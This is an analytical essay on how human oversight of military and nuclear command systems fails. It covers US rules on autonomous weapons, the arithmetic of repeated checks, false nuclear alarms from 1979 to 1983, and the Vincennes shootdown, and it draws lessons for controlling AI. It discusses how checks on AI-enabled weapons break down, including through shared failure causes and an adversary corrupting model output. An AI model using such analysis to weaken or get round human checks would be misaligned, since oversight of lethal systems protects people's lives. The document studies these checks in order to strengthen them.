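# The fallibility of human oversight in military command systems and its lessons for AI

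## What human control of a command system is meant to do

A military command system consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state decides on, orders and carries out the use of weapons. Human oversight relies on the people in this system to catch errors, refuse wrongful orders and stop anyone without authority from firing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. But five years later the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner that they mistook for a fighter. Officials and technology companies now offer human supervision as a safeguard for artificial intelligence too. How well this safeguard works depends on what the supervisor can see, how much time she has and whether anyone will listen to her. Armed forces have several decades of evidence on these matters.

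### From sensor to weapon

A decision to use force involves several steps. A sensor, such as a radar, a satellite or a drone's camera, detects something, and an analyst works out what it is. A commander considers that identification alongside orders, the law and the state of the conflict, and decides whether to act. A crew receives the order, checks that it comes from someone authorised to give it, and fires. In an air-defence battery, these steps may take under a minute, with one person doing two of the jobs, while a planned strike can occupy a large staff for weeks.

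Nuclear weapons have the most elaborate system of command and control. The retired US Air Force general John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions into which American doctrine divides it: force management (keeping weapons and crews ready), planning, situation monitoring, decision-making, and force direction (carrying out the decision or calling it off). The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and an unknown number of non-nuclear networks feed into them. Many people and machines shape the information about an attack before it reaches the president, whose decision is the only part the public tends to picture. Under launch-on-warning, a policy of firing before the enemy's warheads land, the president may have only minutes to act on that information.

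An analyst adds context that the sensor lacks, such as that an exercise is under way, or that the same radar gave the same reading last week and nothing was there. A commander judges whether the expected harm is in proportion to the military gain. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the British air chief marshal Brian Burridge as saying that the law of armed conflict leaves the last assessment of proportionality to the person at the end of the chain. The crew can stop an order by refusing to carry it out. A superior or a court can later hold everyone in the chain to account.

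Unlike judgment and refusal, responsibility works mostly after the event, and a signature is enough to establish it, even if the signer had no real chance to judge. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, much as they already do when a ship runs aground. That seems likely. Such rules would settle who answers for a wrongful strike, but would not in themselves make one less likely.

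### The loop and automation bias

Most discussions of human control refer to a loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the operator does nothing, the first kind of system does not fire, while the second goes on engaging targets.

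DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop these terms. He traces the image of the loop to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. He argues that modern systems are harder to classify. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the one in front, is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on it if the loop means controlling its speed. The same ambiguity applies to the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a piloted fighter and take "plays" from its pilot. Some readers would place that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of it.

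DiNapoli's more damaging complaint is that "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person must contribute. The phrase covers someone who approves every item unread as well as someone who investigates each one. He would have the Pentagon assess "meaningful human control", meaning how far people keep control over the whole process, including its design and testing. The older terms still accurately describe what happens if a person does nothing, but not how well that person is paying attention.

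Attention can fail through *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, when other available evidence points elsewhere. Experimenters have measured it in several professions. Following a machine is often the right thing to do, so the bias lies in ignoring that other evidence. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, they stay out of the loop and monitor the launch closely. Kahn concludes that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard in itself and can add risk by giving more work to someone already under stress.

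### Always and never

Control over weapons must serve two conflicting aims. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they properly order their use, and never to work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians*, his 1992 study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons.

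Almost any device that serves "never" makes "always" harder to guarantee. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. It stops a thief or a rogue officer, but if an attack has cut the line that should carry the code, it also stops a loyal crew that its government has ordered to fire. A government can avoid this by handing out codes in advance, but the officers who hold them can then fire without asking. Feaver distinguished assertive control, in which the political centre keeps the ability to use the weapons to itself, from delegative control, in which it passes that ability down to the field. A state has reason to delegate if it fears a surprise attack on its capital, and reason not to if it fears its own officers.

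A human veto involves the same trade-off, because a person who can stop a wrongful order can also stop a lawful one or delay it until it is useless. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air-defence command, put "always" first when he told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. DiNapoli quotes his reason, which was speed. He argued that machines should do what they can, leaving people the decisions that are ethically theirs. By 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

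### What the rules promise

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems", last revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, these weapons must perform reliably under realistic conditions before anyone uses them, and users must employ them with appropriate care and within the law of war.

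The clause is weaker than many people suppose because it is only a requirement on design. It ensures that people can exercise judgment but not that they will, and it does not require a human in the loop. It also leaves "appropriate" without a clear definition. Kahn regards the breadth as deliberate, since one phrase has to cover every kind of system. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, it does not cover software that proposes targets to a human planner, and DiNapoli finds a regulatory gap here. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is also no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

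The directive may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter what would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to the policy.

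Pentagon doctrine now anticipates less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of the joint targeting manual that was approved in April without announcement. The revised manual describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to human on the loop, though the manual doesn't use that term. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply doesn't contradict the manual, because it describes current practice rather than future systems.

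The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building a military AI tool. According to the radio station KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which is the job of a human on the loop. The sample was small, with ten officials from more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

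In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, in Shanahan's paraphrase, that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, and no binding text appears to have followed it by December 2026. Before that agreement, the State Department had drafted a declaration on responsible military AI that, Shanahan notes, included a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

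The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the government to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and a White House framework repeated this for AI in October 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) explains that, in practice, this has meant people check and analyse what the warning systems show, deal with technical faults, and make the launch decision. The commitment is broader than the agreement with China because the word "informing" extends it to the warning as well as the launch. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), Trump's memorandum replaces the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied, and Breaking Defense describes it as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. It is not clear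 whether the nuclear rule survives that revision.

Congress may put part of it into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. For autonomous weapons generally, the draft would require adequate monitoring data for controllers, a way to intervene or terminate, manual control as a fail-safe, records of how the system selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment,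 but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes that it does not spell out what that judgment would look like.

None of this is law yet. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees were still negotiating a common text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

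### What oversight needs, and how it fails

A person needs four things to stop a wrongful use of force. The first is accurate information about what is happening. The second is enough time, which depends on the decision window, the interval between her learning of a possible threat and the last moment when a decision still matters. The third is the competence to interpret what she sees, including a sense of when the equipment is unreliable. The fourth is the authority to refuse and the will to use it, since she might be unwilling to use a veto that would end her career.

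Meeting one of these conditions well does not make up for missing another. A skilled officer with an hour to think can still approve the wrong strike if the information is false. The rules above cover the conditions unevenly. Monitoring data would help with information, and a means of termination would let an operator use the authority to stop the system, but the Arms Control Association's list of the Senate's requirements includes no minimum time for a decision.

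Oversight can break down through error, through betrayal or incapacity, or through deception by an adversary. Error is an honest mistake by someone loyal and sober. Betrayal and incapacity cover insiders, who have authorised access and can cause harm on purpose or by carelessness, and leaders or guards who are drunk, ill or out of their minds. In deception, people do their jobs properly but rely on information that an enemy has corrupted. The directive covered deception from early on. Its list of causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and attacks through the supply chain.

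The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure does not work against the others. Training and clearer displays reduce error but do not stop a saboteur, who may be highly trained. A two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a critical item or to perform a critical act alone, makes betrayal harder, but two honest officers looking at the same falsified screen are hardly better protected against deception than one.

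### The arithmetic of repeated checks

The usual safeguard against human error is to have more people check each action. Suppose each of *n* checkers misses an error with probability *q*, and any checker who notices it can stop the action. If their misses are independent, the error gets past all of them with probability *q*ⁿ. With invented figures of *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 3, one error in a thousand gets through.

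Independence is a strong assumption. The checkers may read the same sensor, share the same training, or trust whoever signed first. Engineers speak of a *common-cause failure* when several checks fail at once because they share a source, an assumption or a weakness. Let *b* be the share of misses with such a cause. Each checker's *q* then splits in two: a part *bq*, in which everyone misses together, and a part (1−*b*)*q*, in which each misses on her own. The error gets through if the common cause strikes or if all the separate misses happen to coincide, so the probability is roughly

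*bq* + ((1−*b*)*q*)ⁿ.

If *b* is 0.2, which is also an invented value, three checkers let through 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. That is roughly twenty times the figure for independent checks.

Extra checkers also make "always" harder to achieve. If each of *n* checkers independently has probability *r* of wrongly refusing a valid order, the probability that at least one blocks it is 1 − (1−*r*)ⁿ. The table shows both effects, with *r* = 0.05. All its inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters.

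| Checkers | Error passes, independent misses | Error passes, one fifth of misses shared | Valid order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.23 |

With a shared cause, the chance that an error passes never falls below *bq*, here 0.02, however many people sign. Halving *b* lowers that chance to about 0.011 with the same three checkers. It is therefore better to ask where each checker gets her information before asking how many checkers there are. In a 2024 paper, the Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear states keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise use, with a person carrying the result between them. By this arithmetic, that person helps a good deal if she has some other way to test the warning, but very little if she can only pass it on.

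The value of *b* is also hard for people inside the system to know. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may be unaware that AI in neighbouring intelligence systems has shaped their understanding of events. Three advisers who seem to agree independently may all have relied on the output of one model. An adversary who corrupts that output pushes *b* towards 1 and also raises *q*. Each extra signature still increases the chance that a valid order fails.

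## False nuclear warnings, 1979 to 2018

The people who watch for a nuclear attack have minutes to judge whether a warning is real, and so far none has been. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported attacks several times, and officers rejected the report each time. They had different reasons for doubt, and a reason that worked in one incident would not have worked in another.

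### How the American system sorted its alarms

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system after its failures of June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the system relied on two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. An event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other, because they depend on different physics.

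The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, had its post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The third was in the Pentagon, and the fourth, its alternate, was in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results.

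Officers assessed suspicious signals in three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their information. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, or one every three or four days, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Hart and Goldwater count only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

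On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. This is probably the episode in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, in which the Pentagon rang William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, about a launch off the Oregon coast. Odom said afterwards that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible track of one took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor could not have exposed that mistake, because the launch was real. The conferences of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 originated instead in NORAD's own computers.

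### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the event to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. A later summary by the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 ballistic missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live system through human or technical error. Because the scenario imitated a real attack, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, and they began the alerting procedure. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

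Officers at SAC and the Pentagon also received data from the sensors on separate lines, and in under a minute they noticed that the satellites were functioning normally and reporting no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles either. Brown wrote that the conference rejected the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to declare itself confident that there was no attack, and that the test data was on the live system for three of those minutes.

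By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no one had ordered a higher alert for them. Geoffrey Forden of MIT reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Forden's account is compatible with Brown's, since a crew can receive a warning without any change in its formal alert. Kimball's account contradicts Brown's, though Brown had a reason to reassure the president.

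Nobody woke or called Carter. When Senator Hart later asked NORAD why not, its officers said they had thought almost from the outset that the warning was very probably false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes documents recording this exchange and a famous story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, the later defence secretary. In Gates's account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then reported 2,200, and cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski intended to ring the president. The Archive dated the call to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. If he is right, the June alarm came closer to reaching the president than the November one, even though warning officers found it easier to dismiss.

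The press blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion because NORAD was testing software on its live computers, and its commander admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (Government Accountability Office, 1981) reports that the Air Force afterwards spent $16 million on an off-site test facility.

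Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces the first case, on 5 March, to a radar computer that classed a simulated target as real, and the second to an operator in Australia who set a switch wrongly. No forces reacted. For the second test, the organisers had given everyone 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open, which did not prevent the error but let staff recognise the test data immediately.

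### June 1980: a faulty chip

On 3 June SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines, as his instructions required. When the screen cleared, the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. SAC's screen then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

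Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later confirms that the sensors worked properly and detected nothing throughout. Another document from the National Security Archive states that it took two to three minutes to recognize that the data were false.

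The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling one also triggers other actions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off under the standard procedure, and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

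The fault was in the equipment that sent messages out of NORAD. To test its lines, NORAD constantly transmitted a message formatted like an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of outgoing data. On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it produced a second alarm. Some SAC crews again started their engines, though the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the response did not escalate to a threat assessment conference this time. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing data. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with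 the sensors' data first in most conditions.

In both years the false data entered downstream of the sensors, so officers with a direct line to the sensors could check them. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the checks had few causes of failure in common. The oddness of the pattern was a less dependable clue. It helped when a faulty chip scattered twos through the data, but it would have been useless in November 1979, when the false data closely imitated a real attack.

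### September 1983: Petrov's judgment

The Soviet alarm began in the sensor. Forden explains that Soviet satellites, unlike American ones, looked at the edge of the Earth from an elongated orbit, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This was meant to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected a great deal of sunlight towards the satellite. The system, which had been operational for about a year, reported that several missiles had been launched.

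Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that received the satellite data. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that the ground radars showed nothing, but real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. He decided after about five minutes that the alarm was false. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, but the screen showed only five missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Forden quotes him as saying.

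That was a sensible inference from what he knew, but it depended on a guess about American plans. A limited strike against the Soviet leadership would have looked the same. Forden adds that if the glint had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake.

No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as the popular version claims. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, also goes beyond what can be known in drawing the usual lesson that an officer who simply trusted the system could have brought about "worldwide thermonuclear war". Petrov had no control over any missile, and others would have judged his assessment before a recommendation reached the political leadership. When he received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no decision to use nuclear weapons could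 rest on a single system, and that radars and intelligence would have had to confirm the satellites' warning. Moscow had an obvious interest in this account, but Forden also thinks the command may not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new system.

The evidence is also thin. Petrov's former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, spoke publicly about the false alarm in the 1990s, so Petrov is not the only source for the event itself. But he is the only source for his reasoning, which he described years later in interviews that are not entirely consistent. In Forden's summary, he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, whereas in the Post's account he reported it to them as false. He probably spared them a warning marked as valid when they would have had little chance to check it. This lowered the risk of war, but nobody can say how high the risk was before.

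### Hawaii, January 2018

Unlike the machine's alarm that Petrov doubted, the false alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 came from a person who mistook a drill for an attack while the equipment was working. An inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, found that a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift, using a recorded call that purported to come from the military. The recording contained the word "exercise" several times but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer believed the call was real, though others on the shift understood that it was an exercise. He selected the live alert on his computer and confirmed his choice when prompted. At 8:07 a.m. phones across the state displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

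The agency's leaders learned from the military within a few minutes that there was no missile, but their correction did not go out to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. They had not prepared a message for withdrawing an alert, and they spent part of the delay checking whether they needed federal permission to send one. A separate state inquiry found that the same employee had confused drills with real events before.

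One employee could issue the warning alone, but several people had to improvise to withdraw it. Requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped the alert, because colleagues in the same room had understood the call correctly. The state introduced this requirement afterwards. The employee also had only a telephone call to go on, whereas the American duty officers of 1979 could compare the screen with satellite data. No weapon depended on his decision, so the Hawaii case is evidence about warning procedures rather than launch decisions.

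### What an alarm is worth

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Let *p* be the probability of an attack in a given hour, *d* the probability that the system detects a real one, and *f* the probability of a false alarm in an hour without one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of an attack once the alarm has sounded:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1−*p*)).

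In an invented example, a warning system has a 99% chance of detecting a real attack (*d* = 0.99) and gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours (*f* = 0.0001). In a calm period, when the chance of an attack in any given hour (*p*) is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00000099 divided by about 0.000101, or roughly 1%. About 99 in 100 alarms are therefore false, even though the system is very good. If a crisis raises *p* to one in a thousand, an alarm from the same system has a 91% chance of being real.

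The table adds a second sensor with the same error rates. It assumes that the two err independently and that the second has had time to detect an attack.

| Chance of attack in that hour | After the alarm | If the second sensor is silent | If the second sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% | over 99.9% |

Officers quickly judged the 1979 and 1980 warnings false because sensors that should have detected an attack found nothing. Petrov could not rule out an attack this way in 1983, because ground radars could not yet have detected any missiles.

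All the alarms an officer sees in peacetime are false, so she learns to doubt them. If she carries that habit into a war, she will be wrong about 91% of the time under the invented figures, and bombers that should disperse will stay on the runway. Experience will not correct her, because the probability of attack can rise a thousandfold in a week while the screen looks the same. The false-alarm rate may change too. The four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 amount to about one every 3,000 to 4,000 hours. At that rate, 75 to 80% of wartime alarms would be real, rather than 91%. More exercises and missile launches during a crisis would lower that share further.

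Even if an attack is 91% likely, launching is the better choice only if a mistaken launch would do less than about ten times the harm that waiting would add if the attack were real. For a state whose submarines can retaliate after the first warheads land, a mistaken launch would probably do much more harm than that. Odom made a related argument in a 1979 White House memo, published by the National Security Archive (2019). He opposed a plan to launch Minuteman missiles on electronic warning because the sensors were not good enough and the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

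Minor, reversible precautions make sense at far lower probabilities, and Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's order to start engines on those grounds. But each side may see the other's precautions, which in Bayes' terms would raise its own *p*. In June 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

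### No launch so far

American officials found these episodes reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the erroneous information, and that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that human safeguards left no chance of any irretrievable action. The GAO was less reassured, judging in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis and testifying in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

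The record is some evidence that the risk of accidental war is low. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) know of no accidental war and point out that nuclear states have spent vast sums to prevent one. Fear of retaliation also gives everyone in the chain of command a reason to doubt an alarm. But it is unclear how small a risk the record can establish.

The risk of a false alarm ending in a launch may be tiny, but the count of safe endings can't establish that. Suppose that the four American threat assessment conferences and the Soviet alarm of 1983 each had the same chance of ending in a launch. Even if that chance had been 45%, all five would have ended safely about one time in twenty, so five safe endings can't rule out, at the usual 95% standard, a failure rate that nobody would accept. The 147 display conferences rule out a risk above about 2% per alarm,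 but at the 1979 rate of 78 a year, a 2% risk would still mean one or two launches every year. Most of those alarms were also minor and tested nobody very hard.

Survivorship bias weakens the inference further. If a false alarm had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no one left to compile lists of false alarms. Anyone able to read the record would therefore find no such war in it, whether the risk had been small or large. Secrecy also distorts the record. The Archive's documents revealed a third alarm, on 28 May 1980, that had gone unnoticed for three decades.

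Political conditions in 1979 and 1980 were bad but not desperate, and no Soviet attack seemed imminent. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, stressed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of accidents with American nuclear weapons. According to the Archive's summary, he argued that if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a grave dispute with Moscow, officers might have been more nervous and might have launched bombers or worse. He also thought that officials who blamed a chip or a tape were avoiding the faults in their design of the command system, and so learned little. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also discusses the danger of such a coincidence.

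The year 1983 is a partial exception. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, Soviet fear of an American attack was acute at the time, and in February the KGB had ordered its foreign stations to look for signs of one. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also passed without a launch. So people have rejected alarms in tense times, but only on a handful of occasions, and in 1983 the screen showed five missiles rather than hundreds.

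In 1980 the staff showed that they could dismiss a false warning of attack, which is the "never" half of the requirement. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, a question that cannot be answered by studying false alarms.

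### A numerical ceiling

If the record cannot show that human control is safe enough, a state might try to calculate the risk. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear powers agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for instance 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and configure their command systems to stay below it. In their view, a promise to keep a human in the loop prescribes a method but guarantees no particular level of safety. They base their proposal on the regulation of nuclear power. By 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation, and it left designers some freedom in how to meet such goals.

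The method is an event tree. An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist, and estimates how often it happens. She then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails in turn. In an invented example, if one such report occurs every ten years and three safeguards each miss one case in a hundred, the result is 0.1 × 0.01³, or 1 in 10,000,000 per year. She repeats this for every initiating event and adds up the results. If the total exceeds the ceiling, the state must remove the AI from that function or strengthen a safeguard.

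The calculated risk depends heavily on how often the operators fail to catch a false alarm. If they miss one in ten, as they might when a crisis has made an attack plausible, the risk is ten times the ceiling. Shared causes of failure raise it more. If a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a shared source, the formula for repeated checks gives a probability of about 0.002 that all three miss, and the risk is 2,000 times the ceiling. The historical record is too short to settle which figures are right, since showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year would take some 30 million years without an accidental launch.

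Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They note that the technique handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They still think the attempt is worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. They seem right about this, since an analyst who has to assign a number to "operator checks the source data" must find out whether the operator has another source to check and how many minutes she has to check it. But the cases from 1979 to 1983 offer no way to certify that the total is below 1 in 10,000,000.

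## The shooting down of Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Iranian airliner, which was climbing, for a fighter diving at their ship. Their radar was working well, and like the officers who rejected the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980, they could have checked the apparent threat against data straight from the sensors.

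The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the cruiser's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position second by second and the buttons most operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles.

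### A gun battle under an air route

Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and missile system that can track many aircraft at once. The United States had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May of that year an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and commanders afterwards received rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force. A standing directive required American crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

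That morning Iranian gunboats fired toward the cruiser's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery pursued them, entered Iranian waters and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. Four minutes later flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a route that ran over the battle. Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes was directing both ships and soon had charge of a third, the frigate Sides. At 06:50 a round jammed in Vincennes's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its rear gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew fought.

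The table sets the recorded flight beside what the crew did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Greenwich time | Distance from Vincennes | Recorded altitude | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | about 7,000 ft | Rogers proposes to fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
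| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | 15 miles | over 11,000 ft | Reports of a descent begin |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

### How the airliner became an F-14

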